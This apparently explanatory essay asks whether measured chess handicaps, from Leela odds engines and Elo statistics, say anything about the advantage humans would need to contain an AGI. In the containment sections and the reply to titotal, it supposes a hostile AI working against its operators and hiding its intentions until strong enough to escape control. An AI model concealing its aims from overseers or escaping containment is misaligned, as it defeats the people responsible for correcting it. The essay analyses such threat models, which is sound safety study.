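# Why board-game handicaps can be measured and handicaps for containing an AGI may not be

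## What a handicap is and what might be inferred from it

A handicap in a board game evens the contest by restricting the stronger player or giving the weaker one an advantage. In chess, where a handicap is also called odds, the stronger player might start without a knight or a queen, or the weaker player might make several moves before the other replies. In Go, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before play begins. Two players can repeat a game as often as they like, so they can estimate fairly well what a given handicap is worth.

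Some writers on AI safety have used game handicaps as a guide to whether people could contain an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here an AI at least as able as people at nearly all tasks. The worry is that such a system might work against the people who run it and outwit them. Those people would still have large advantages. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal points to the electricity and physical servers that an AI would depend on, and to the world's armies. Titotal, an amateur chess player, also beat Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than any human, when it started without its queen. This raises the question of whether a large enough advantage would also let humans contain an AGI, and whether anyone could know beforehand how large it must be.

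### Closed games, exploits and containment

Containment means keeping an AI from acting on the world except through channels its operators allow. AI companies already practise it. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, during research. A handicap in this setting is anything the operators withhold from the AI or keep for themselves, such as network access, computing power, time, or knowledge of how the monitoring works.

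On paper, chess is a closed game, a contest whose rules, legal moves and winning condition are fixed and known to both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Logical game*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes this version from the chess people play in the real world. A real player could drug an opponent or rearrange the pieces while the opponent looks away. Neither would be possible in a universe that contained only the board and two disembodied players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics.

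A companion entry, *Rich domain*, ranks domains by how rich they are. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if people cannot search it for all of the best strategies and cannot easily rule out an outcome using what they know of its workings. The scale rises from closed tic-tac-toe through closed chess, closed Go, tic-tac-toe between physical players, the human brain and the internet to the world at large. Tic-tac-toe between physical players ranks above closed Go because two people in a room can do things other than draw noughts and crosses.

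An exploit is a way of winning or getting out that the defender did not foresee. It need not break a rule. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, lists ways to win at chess such as bribing the referee and switching pieces on the board, but also choosing a move that is especially likely to fool the particular opponent, which is legal.

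Perfect play always reaches the best result the position allows against any opponent. In tic-tac-toe that result is a draw, and people can learn to get it every time, so even a flawless machine can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes this point, on the condition that the machine can't turn some of its transistors into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent.

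Perfect play is also a weaker standard than it sounds. If a position is lost against correct replies, no move can secure better than a loss, so every move counts as perfect, even one that gives a fallible opponent no trouble.

### The Elo formula

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, such that the difference between two ratings predicts the average score. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

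E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

If the players have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and each has an expected score of one half. If A is rated 400 points lower, the exponent is 1 and A's expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The 9% is an average score, not exactly a chance of winning. A could score 9% over a hundred games with 9 wins and 91 losses, or with 18 draws and 82 losses.

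titotal used an online calculator to put the amateur's rating at about 1100, while the engine, Stockfish 14, has an estimated rating of 3549. The gap of 2,449 points gives an exponent of about 6.12, so the amateur's expected score on even terms is roughly 1 in 1.3 million.

That number deserves little trust, because curves that fit the observed games about equally well can disagree widely at gaps outside them. The formula uses a logistic curve, while the official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a normal one. For gaps at which people commonly play each other, the choice hardly matters. At 400 points, the table gives the weaker player 8% and the formula gives 9%. Above 735 points, the table gives the weaker player zero. At 2,449 points, the normal curve itself puts the amateur's expected score below one in 10^17, more than a hundred billion times smaller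 than the formula does. The blogger guesses that the real chance is about that of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code, which would be an exploit, and neither curve accounts for exploits.

The right handicap for two players is the break-even handicap, at which each scores 50% on average. If a player would score 9% against an opponent on even terms but scores 50% with an extra piece, the piece is worth 400 rating points between those two players. It may be worth more or less between another pair.

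A handicap that brings the players to break-even makes for a good game of chess, but a containment system that failed half the time would be useless. By the Elo formula, raising the expected score from 50% to 99.9% takes another 1,200 points of advantage. A containment handicap would therefore have to be far past break-even, where the formula is least reliable.

### Four inferences

People who reason from chess handicaps to AGI draw at least four different conclusions and sometimes conflate them. Let h(s) be the smallest handicap with which humans would reliably beat an opponent of skill s.

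The existence claim is that some handicap would be enough for humans to prevail against whatever AGI they face, so h(s) exists. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this way from AlphaZero, the chess program DeepMind revealed in 2017. Using rough values for the pieces, it calculates that a grandmaster should reliably beat AlphaZero if the program started without its queen, and concludes, "Superintelligence is not omnipotence." The existence claim holds only if large enough human advantages would close off every way the AI could win.

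On one reading the claim is trivially true, since an AGI that nobody switches on will not escape. One reviewer on the forum copy of the Stockfish post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, found the claim obvious for a similar reason, namely that one can of course beat something smarter if one has more options than it does. The claim becomes interesting when the AGI must remain useful under the handicap, because then the operators cannot take away all its options.

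A much bolder inference is the size claim, that we can infer from game results how large the handicap must be. This would need a way to convert chess pieces into things like network access or the number of people on watch, and some reason to think that h(s) grows with s in the same way in both contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of an inference this strong. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure from measurements of water flowing through a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern the water and the twisting of the structure. Nobody has proposed a shared equation for chess and containment, and titotal explicitly declines to make the size claim, writing that the experiment reveals very little about what a queen's worth of advantage would be against a real AGI.

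The limit claim is the inference that the handicap needed stops growing because skill has an upper limit. In symbols, h(s) stays below some fixed bound however large s becomes. A single handicap would then be enough for every AI, however strong. This is easy to confuse with the existence claim, which allows the handicap needed to grow without limit as AIs get stronger. The blogger's wording, that at some level of imbalance the task becomes too difficult "no matter how high the intelligence", fits either claim. The limit claim requires the contest to have a best possible performance, beyond which more skill gains nothing. For the claim to be useful in practice, the bound must also be low enough that humans can provide a handicap that large.

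The last inference, the method claim, is that people can find the handicap they need by trial and error, as chess players do. Someone could reject every number from chess and still accept this claim, because it relies only on the procedure of starting with a large handicap, watching the results and adjusting. The procedure works only if people notice and survive their failures, and if the opponent's behaviour in one trial is a fair guide to its behaviour in the next. It doesn't work for a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

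AI companies already follow this procedure in part. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught. Because OpenAI survived these failures and could learn from them, it was able to pause access, build new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restore limited access.

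### When a difference defeats an analogy

All four inferences are arguments by analogy. Chess resembles containment in some respects (two sides with opposed aims, unequal skill, advantages that might make up for it), so a further property of chess probably holds for containment too. A long list of differences between the two does not by itself show that such an argument fails, because any two things differ in countless ways. Another reviewer of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* made the natural objection that chess is different, calling the analogy stretched at best and complaining, fairly, that the post barely argues for it.

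In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed the stricter condition that an analogy becomes unacceptable when the new case is found to lack an essential property of the familiar one. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. The theory of flow depends on the fluid being conserved, so they had to abandon the analogy when they discovered that heat is not conserved.

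The word "essential" is a problem here because whether a difference is essential depends on what one wants to infer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, rectangles are flat and boxes are solid, which seems an essential difference. Yet a mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter can sensibly conjecture that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

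Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, builds this into the test. The arguer must first show what connects the known similarities to the further property in the familiar case, which for the rectangles is a particular proof. The critic may then ask whether the new case is known to lack anything the connection relies on. Bartha calls such a lack a critical disanalogy. A difference therefore defeats an inference only if the inferred property depends on the feature that differs.

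The encyclopedia also uses an example from English law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the drink. A later court applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. A lift has little in common with a bottle of ginger beer, but the passengers could not inspect it either. A crane is more like a lift than ginger beer is, yet the principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

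A single difference between two cases can defeat one conclusion drawn from comparing them and be irrelevant to another. The workman's chance to inspect the crane defeats the inference that its maker is liable. It doesn't affect the inference that another crane with the same defects would also be dangerous, because metal gives way whether or not anyone has inspected it.

An analogy that fails the test can still have a true conclusion. Even if chess is no evidence that humans could contain an AGI, they might be able to for reasons unrelated to chess. A difference between the two cases defeats the inference only if it is known. If nobody can tell whether the new case has the feature in question, the analogy is weaker but has not failed.

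### Four differences to test

Critics of the chess analogy raise many differences, and four of them bear directly on the inferences above.

- Fixed rules. Neither chess player can change the rules during a game. An AGI and its operators would work within laws of physics that people know only in part, and within human rules that either side might break.
- Listed moves. A chess program can generate every legal move in a position. Nobody has such a list for an AI with a network connection or a person to talk to. This is a separate matter from the rules, since physical law can stay exactly as it is without anyone being able to list what it permits.
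- Limits on skill. Chess has perfect play, and no player can get a better result than the position allows against correct replies. The contest between an AGI and its operators may or may not have a comparable ceiling. A reply to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests looking at machine play in tic-tac-toe, then chess, then Go, and extrapolating to richer domains, which the commenter thinks leads to a different lesson from the essay's.
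- Repeatable matches. After a loss, chess players set up the pieces and start again with a different handicap if they like. Some attempts at containing an AGI might be critical tries.

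## How a chess handicap is measured

To measure a chess handicap, the organisers first fix which pieces the stronger side starts without, who plays White, and how much thinking time each player gets (the time control). The two sides then play many games under these conditions. The stronger side's total score gives it a performance rating, which is the rating at which a player without the handicap would expect the same score against the same opponents. This rating is also the handicap's break-even point, because by the Elo formula an opponent with that rating would score 50% against the handicapped side.

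To find a break-even handicap, the organisers keep the handicap fixed and look for the opponent who makes the match even, instead of trying different handicaps with the same two players. This is easier when the stronger side is a program that can play all day and human opponents of every strength are available.

Most recent measurements use Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program. Volunteers have trained versions of it to start with pieces missing and to exploit human mistakes. These versions play anyone who challenges them on Lichess, a free chess site. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and tests them, runs them on home computers.

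### Choosing the conditions

The choice of which pieces to remove also affects what the games measure. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, a post by Leela Chess Zero, explains how the project chose starting positions for one of these engines. The project removes pieces but not pawns, because a missing pawn changes the openings and can let Leela bring its other pieces out faster, which reduces the handicap. When it removes a rook, it always takes the one on the queen's side, so that Leela can still castle on the king's side. It removes bishops only in pairs, because each bishop moves on squares of a single colour and removing just one distorts the pawn play for much of the game.

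In games at queen odds, playing White rather than Black is worth about 100 rating points, more than in ordinary chess. A preliminary leaderboard for these games therefore corrects for colour. It also corrects for the time control by converting every result to its equivalent in a game of five minutes plus three seconds a move.

### The Jerusalem event

On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela under stricter conditions than in casual online games. According to Kaufman's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, published by Leela Chess Zero, the organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and ruled out cheating. The humans mostly played on real boards and had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, a slow time control known as classical. Leela played at blitz (fast chess) speed, in up to 12 games at once, on a single graphics card.

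Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds, with Leela playing White. The 17 humans in those games had FIDE ratings from 1900 to 2463. For comparison, the usual rating thresholds are 2300 for the title of FIDE Master, 2400 for International Master and 2500 for grandmaster. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Its score was therefore

p = (18 + 8/2)/31 = 22/31, or about 71%

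Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating difference D that corresponds to a score of p:

D = 400 × log10(p/(1 - p)) = 400 × log10(22/9), or about 155 points

Adding this to the field's average gives Leela a performance rating of 2321. On these results, a human rated 2321 would be expected to score 50% against Leela at rook odds in classical chess.

Thirty-one games are a small sample, so luck could have changed that number a lot. The individual results (ones, halves and zeros) had a standard deviation of about 0.376. Dividing by the square root of 31 gives a standard error of 0.068 for the average score. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 58% to 84%. In rating points this is 54 to 291 above the field, which puts the break-even opponent somewhere between 2220, well below a FIDE Master, and 2460, a solid International Master.

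The range shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it would take four times as many games. With 124 games and the same score, the range would be about 2270 to 2380.

Adding more games would not remove other sources of error. Twelve of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. If the field was 50 points stronger than its ratings indicated, the break-even point would also be 50 points higher. The two players who won at rook odds in the first round moved to knight odds in the second, and both lost. They might well have scored above average in a second game at rook odds, so moving them probably had the opposite effect, making Leela look stronger at those odds than it was.

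The Elo formula also assumes that one number describes a player against all opponents, which isn't quite true of Leela. It performed at 2417 in 17 games against titled players and at about 2210 in the other 14. A gap that size could be luck in so few games, but Kaufman reports the same pattern in Leela's games generally. He attributes it to Leela's settings, which treat the opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. As a result, if the opening goes well for the human, Leela will often allow an early draw by repeating moves. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose.

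Kaufman estimates that the break-even opponent at rook odds is rated about 2400, which is higher than the event's result but inside its 95% range. For knight odds, the estimate is about 2600. Kaufman cites Leela's win at knight odds against the top-rated player, an International Master, as confirmation, but one game is weak evidence because a player of that strength would often lose a single game even if the true figure were 2400. Leela played only five games at two-knight odds, winning one, losing one and drawing three, for a performance rating of 1743. Kaufman suspects that the true figure is closer to 2000, because three of those games were against 12- and 13-year-olds who were probably underrated.

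Kaufman also looked up the humans' accuracy scores on Lichess, which uses the engine Stockfish to judge how close a player's moves came to the best ones. No human won with an accuracy below 97%. Some lost with 90 to 92%, and some drew with as much as 94%. Leela usually reduced its deficit gradually until one serious human error made the game close, and then won as the human made further small errors. The humans who beat it simplified the position into an endgame they could win.

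The finding that the losers had made mistakes is partly a matter of logic, because a player who starts a rook up has a winning position even against correct replies, and only that player's own errors can change the result. The accuracy figures add an estimate of how few errors an extra rook can offset, although the 97% threshold comes from only five wins.

### Why the same piece has different values

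The value of a handicap in rating points depends heavily on the players' strength. In 2008 Kaufman estimated that a knight was worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player was near the level of an International Master. Kaufman, then rated about 2400, had played many knight-odds games with students and estimated that he would break even against an 1800 player, a gap of only 600 points. An 1800 player could probably give a knight to a 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900. Between eight-year-olds of average strength, a knight was worth perhaps 50 points. Beginners lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra piece makes little difference.

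Kaufman published more detailed estimates in 2024. They apply to games of ten minutes plus ten seconds a move and use Chess.com ratings. The table below shows the estimates for a player rated 1600.

| Handicap | Break-even opponent when the 1600 player gives it | Gap | Break-even opponent when the 1600 player receives it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 1341 | 259 | 1949 | 349 |
| Rook | 1271 | 329 | 2088 | 488 |
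| Two knights | 1134 | 466 | 2484 | 884 |
| Queen | 991 | 609 | 3333 | 1,733 |

A queen is worth 609 rating points when this player gives it as a handicap to someone weaker, and almost three times as much when the same player receives that handicap from someone stronger. The figures for the strongest opponents are partly guesswork, and engines trained to play at odds have since changed those estimates. Still, the pattern shows that a piece isn't worth a fixed number of rating points, even within chess, which makes the size claim harder to defend.

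A Leela Chess Zero post gives a rough rate for Leela's own games of about 70 rating points per point of material, counting a knight as 3 points and a queen as 9. At that rate, starting without a queen should be 210 rating points harder for Leela when the opponent has both knights than when the opponent is missing one. The same post reports a gap of more than 400 rating points between these two handicaps for the project's earlier engines.

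Time matters about as much as material. Kaufman compared the Jerusalem result with blitz games that Leela had played at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly at three minutes plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Its opponents averaged 2714, which gives it a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above the classical result. People are usually estimated to play around 500 points worse at that speed, so Kaufman concludes that a handicap game widens the difference. But the two sets of opponents were very different, and Leela seems to perform better against stronger players. Against titled players in Jerusalem it achieved 2417, which is 492 points below the blitz figure, and the usual estimate accounts for a gap of that size.

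A piece's value also changes during the game. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Kaufman points out that these are endgame values and mislead about the starting position, where the rooks are stuck behind their pawns. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* gives starting values of 3 for the knight, 3.5 for the bishop, 4 for the rook and 8 for the queen, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. By these values, rook odds are closer to a handicap of one knight than of two, whereas the textbook values make them nearly as large as two knights.

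The measured value of a handicap also depends partly on the engine's training. Two rooks are worth more than a queen in textbooks and about the same on Kaufman's scale, but Leela performs much better without its queen than without both rooks. Kaufman notes that nobody had yet trained a version of Leela specifically to play without two rooks, and that doing so might change the comparison.

### Prize challenges and online games

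Events like the one in Jerusalem are rare because they need many strong players to give up most of a day. Prize challenges on Lichess are a cheaper way to attract such players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes one in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could make a winning score over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours.

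The players first had three minutes each for the whole game. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second a move. It still took several days and several failed attempts by grandmasters before Jeffery Xiong won the prize. Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, had a losing record on the first day but won 20 to 14 overall. The next best at this speed was the International Master Felix Xie, who lost 25 to 32.

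Kaufman calculated four performance ratings for Leela from the same set of more than 400 games at the slower speed: 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2614 on its classical scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. The results differ because the opponents had a different rating on each scale, as each organisation calculates ratings from results among its own players. A break-even rating therefore means little unless the scale is also given.

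A prize for the first winner is also a poor way to find the break-even point. In games without draws, a player exactly equal to Leela would have a winning score after 30 games about 43% of the time, and if enough slightly weaker players try, one of them will probably succeed too. The 400 games are better evidence than the identity of the winner, but the prize gave players a reason to take risks they might have avoided in an ordinary match, because draws, which they found fairly easy to get, did little to help them win it.

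Kaufman opened a second challenge on 21 March 2026, with Leela missing both knights and three minutes for each player. This time the prize was for the first player to reach at least ten wins and have more wins than losses overall, with no limit on the number of games. Under those rules, a player exactly as strong as Leela, with unlimited patience, would be certain to get ahead eventually. Kaufman expected that winning would again take a player of roughly Xiong's standard. But the International Master Kacper Drozdowski had given some reason to doubt this a few days earlier by convincingly beating the two-knight version in test games with an extra second a move.

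In *Queen for Knight challenge*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) doubted that blitz games prove anything, because people blunder so easily in them, and asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman answered that strong players won't play long games for small prizes, that undetected cheating is more likely in longer games, and that one can take several hundred points off a blitz result. That correction is accurate only to within perhaps a hundred points, because the difference between blitz and classical play at rook odds is so uncertain, and blitz results are therefore weaker evidence about careful play than about blitz.

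The largest dataset comes from ordinary players. By 6 December 2025, Leela's odds-trained engines had played 1,002,197 games on Lichess, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. With so many games, the sampling error is almost negligible, but nobody chose the players or controlled how they played.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on an online forum, sorts some of these games by handicap, time control and the human's rating. To estimate a break-even rating for each handicap, the post's author fitted a logistic curve to the results and took the rating at which it crosses 50%. Too few strong players had taken part at the smaller handicaps, so those estimates are extrapolations beyond the data. The author thinks that all the estimates overstate Leela's strength, perhaps by a couple of hundred points.

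One likely reason is that people who keep winning get bored and stop, or move on to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing continue to play. Suppose two players have the same rating, but one wins 70% of games against Leela and the other wins 30%. If they play equally often, their combined score is 50%. If the one who wins more stops after 10 games and the other plays 90, together they win 34 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that makes Leela look 115 points stronger than it is.

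People who play many games distort the data in the same way. One user with more than a thousand games caused a visible spike in one of the post's graphs. Kaufman's *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"* mentions another player, rated 2008, who had lost 110 games in a row at knight odds.

How people play against a machine also affects the measurement. Leela replies quickly, and the author suspects that many humans speed up to match it and play worse than they would against another person. A commenter on the post added that players may resign early, since the games don't affect their ratings and they can always start another.

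Some biases favour the human player instead. Another commenter played about 70 games at queen odds and more or less kept going until their overall score passed 50%. Anyone who stops at that point will have a good-looking record, whatever their skill.

### What makes the measurement possible

Despite these errors, chess players can measure a handicap to within a few hundred rating points, and they know how to measure it more accurately. They can do this because chess meets the requirements of the method claim.

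Every game starts from the same position, so 31 games can count as 31 samples of one contest. But the human players learn between games. Xiong needed more than a day to get ahead, and credited earlier practice against the queen-odds engine.

The result of a chess game is rarely in dispute. In Jerusalem only two results out of 38 were in doubt. One player entered a wrong move on the computer just before forcing a draw, and the organisers counted the game as drawn. Another game ended when Leela's computer crashed in a drawn position that the human would probably have lost. Kaufman calculated that counting this game as a win for Leela would raise its two-knight rating from 1743 to 1813.

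Losing a game also does little harm. The player who lost 110 games in a row used up only some time and could start another game at once. Those defeats were useful for measurement because they showed that a one-knight handicap was far too small for a player of that strength.

Finally, the opponent has to stay the same from one game to the next, or at least change only when someone changes it. Leela's developers change it often. In February 2025 they introduced a new search method that made the engines much stronger, and they later refined it. On the day of the millionth game, they replaced the queen-odds network with one that tested about 50 points better. The forum thread *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* describes an engine that its developers had expected to be evenly matched at knight odds with players rated around 2400 on Lichess. After the upgrade, it was easily beating such players even when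 it started without either knight.

Changes like these can spoil a comparison. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela by 14 to 2 at knight odds and a later one by 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. By the Elo formula, Nakamura's second result was about 200 points better. But Leela's hardware had improved between the matches, and Nakamura had White in eight of the fourteen rook-odds games, so the scores alone don't show how much the larger handicap helped. Kaufman knows when each upgrade took place, so the older games can be excluded. The blitz figures that Kaufman compared with Jerusalem include only games played after the February 2025 upgrade.

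## The view that enough resources beat intelligence

titotal's games against Stockfish were a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in going into the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal answered that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, and even Stockfish, with the help of an extra queen.

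### The games against Stockfish

At queen odds, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering the queen. With two extra bishops, titotal won two games and lost two. At rook odds, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played about 30 more before winning one, a win rate of roughly 2%. At knight odds, titotal lost every game.

titotal won by avoiding large blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If the players then exchange all their knights and bishops, 27 points remain against 18, or 50% more. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped less because Stockfish had usually won back much of the material by the time titotal could bring the rook into play. Weak players benefit little from any extra piece. As a child,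 titotal often lost to their much stronger father even when he played without a queen.

The argument against Miles is sound but limited. If a superior opponent always won, whatever the handicap, Stockfish would beat an amateur even when playing without its queen. It lost nine times out of ten, so a superior opponent does not always win. Anyone predicting the outcome of a conflict between humans and an AGI therefore has to consider the resources each side would have.

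titotal thinks that humanity's advantages in armies, electricity and servers would count for most if people caught a rogue AI early. "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm," the post remarks. Humans might also have the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control, which with enough resources behind it might defeat a more intelligent one.

titotal declines to make the size claim, but does think that the equivalent of a queen against an AGI would have to be far more than 30% more people, since human generals have often won battles while vastly outnumbered. The real world also offers secrets, new technology and chances for betrayal, all of which, in titotal's view, favour the more intelligent side.

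One reader replied that catching the AI early is a battle of wits too, because a hostile AGI would not reveal itself while it was weak. This is a serious problem for the argument. An AI that could hide its intentions would have some choice about how large a handicap it faced, whereas a chess player can't postpone the game until the missing queen is back on the board. Another reader pointed to strategy video games, where human players reliably beat the computer even though it often gets far more resources at the higher difficulty levels. The side with more resources therefore wins some games and loses others, and the experiment supports only the claim that there are games in which enough resources beat intelligence.

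### Two objections to using Stockfish

Readers of the forum copy also doubted that Stockfish was a good example of what a very strong player can do without a queen.

One objection was that nobody had trained Stockfish on positions like the start of a queen-odds game. A commenter noted that this position would never arise from Stockfish's own play, because Stockfish would never lose its queen on the first move. The human plays familiar chess with an extra piece, while the program has to play something it wasn't built for. Another commenter thought this mattered less, because Stockfish has to evaluate many bad positions during its search to avoid them.

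The other objection was that Stockfish chooses its moves assuming the opponent will reply perfectly. At queen odds, every move loses to perfect replies, so Stockfish will often allow the exchanges that titotal was hoping for.

Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, gives an example of the difference between playing a perfect opponent and playing a person. A player in a lost position has two moves. One gives up a rook, after which any competent opponent wins. The other allows a forced checkmate that begins with a sacrifice even a grandmaster might miss. Both moves lose against perfect play, and the second loses faster, but it is clearly better against a person because, as Kaufman puts it, a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance.

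titotal had half anticipated this objection, remarking after the rook-odds games that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish by choosing traps that a particular opponent would find difficult. One commenter went further and suggested using the huge databases of online games to build an engine that was superhuman at trapping people. Little more than a year later, such engines existed.

### Training an engine to give odds

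A Leela team member who goes by Naphthalin suggested that the program would play much better at odds with contempt, a setting that makes it evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. Kaufman recalls that for the first year the odds engines were just ordinary Leela with contempt. Volunteers then began training neural networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger.

Marcogio9 (2024) describes the training in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. The team had the contempt version play knight-odds games against another engine that imitated strong human players, and used these games to adjust Leela's network. The new network learned from positions with a missing knight and from an opponent that made human mistakes. This addressed both objections at once, so the improvement alone doesn't show which mattered more.

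Leela normally uses the same kind of search as AlphaZero. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and at each point spends more time on the moves that look best for the player whose turn it is. The longer it searches, the stronger the replies it expects from its opponent. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that this eventually harms its play in odds games. Against a fixed opponent at queen odds, Leela won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% when it examined 800, but only 25% when it examined 20,000.

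Joshi's alternative, called search-contempt, limits how good the imagined opponent can become. Suppose the limit is ten visits to a position in which the opponent is to move, and that Leela has spent seven of them on reply A and three on reply B. From then on, it continues to sample A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, even if further search shows that B is a terrible mistake. In general, the probability of sampling reply a is

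P(a) = N(a)/N

where N is the limit and N(a) is the number of those first N visits that went to a. Leela's own moves are still subject to the ordinary search. It can therefore think further ahead without also imagining an opponent who sees everything it sees.

With this method, Leela's win rate rose from 37% at 100 positions to 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000. If win rates are treated as scores in the Elo formula, the two methods differ by about 450 rating points at 20,000 positions. Joshi reports a smaller gain of around 150 points against people online. Since only the search differed, these results support the objection about perfect replies. They also show that extra computing power, which makes an engine stronger at ordinary chess, can make it weaker in odds games.

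Unfamiliar positions also seem to matter, though not in proportion to the missing material. In the team's early tests with contempt alone, Leela played reasonably well when missing a rook and a knight but poorly when missing only a bishop.

The trained engines play differently. They avoid even exchanges for the same reason titotal sought them. Kaufman explains that, against any opponent, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Leela often keeps the position closed, so that the human can't easily make progress without giving back material. According to Leela Chess Zero, the humans needed more than 70 moves on average to win in the queen-for-knight challenge. That leaves many chances for a mistake, especially with only a few minutes on the clock.

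### Knight odds from 2020 to 2025

Matches at knight odds show how much these changes mattered, because the handicap stayed the same while the engines improved. The human scores below count a draw as half a point.

| Date | Human | Engine | Time for the human | Human wins, draws, losses | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon | Komodo | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 5, 0, 1 | 83% |
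| March 2024 | David Navara | Leela with contempt | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 6, 2, 2 | 70% |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Odds-trained Leela | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 2, 2, 14 | 17% |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Odds-trained Leela | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 1, 7, 6 | 32% |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Odds-trained Leela | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 2, 5, 1 | 56% |

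All five humans were grandmasters. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that Komodo was the reigning computer world champion when it played Smerdon. It was rated about 900 points higher than Smerdon, enough for an expected score of over 99% without a handicap. About three-quarters of respondents to a pre-match survey predicted a resounding win for Komodo.

Smerdon blundered the extra knight back almost at once in the first game and lost, but the other five games went much better. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes giving up pawns to force exchanges of queens and rooks, and choosing openings that kept the centre blocked and limited Komodo's tactics. These weren't always the objectively strongest moves, but Smerdon chose them to suit the opponent, which Komodo had not been built to do.

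Smerdon was puzzled that so few people had predicted a close match. They had to weigh a huge difference in skill against a winning material advantage, and Smerdon suspects that most considered only one. Those who worked a lot with chess computers tended to back Komodo, while older players tended to back the human. Even people who knew chess well could not judge the size of a handicap without trying it.

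Navara prepared for the match against Leela by playing through more than 250 of its games. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) lists the principles that came out of this preparation: keep the king safe, exchange queens, keep the position simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. Navara won the first two games so easily that the players switched to a faster time control, and both of his losses came at the faster speeds. Leela ran on four powerful graphics cards, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the result.

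The match against Liang, nine months later, is a good comparison because he and Navara had almost identical ratings. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives separate results for the games at three minutes plus two seconds a move. Navara won four of these, drew one and lost one, a score of 75%. Liang drew four and lost six, a score of 20%. The Elo formula puts the gap between those scores at about 430 points. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be mostly luck. The main change between the matches was the specialised network.

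Lenderman's match was unofficial, so its result is harder to compare with the others, but it still contrasts sharply with earlier attempts at the same speed. Komodo Dragon, a successor to Smerdon's opponent, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. Marcogio9 calls this the best previous result.

Extra time continued to help the humans. Liang won one and drew three of the four slower games in his match. Benjamin, who was rated 2473 and had advised IBM during Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, narrowly won his match at a classical time control. After he won the first two games, the team raised Leela's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, and Leela outscored him from then on. Kaufman (2025) acknowledges in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that this may have been a coincidence. Shortly after the match, Fabiano Caruana,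 then ranked second in the world, lost to Leela 8.5 to 0.5 in blitz at knight odds.

### Queen odds and the AlphaZero forecast

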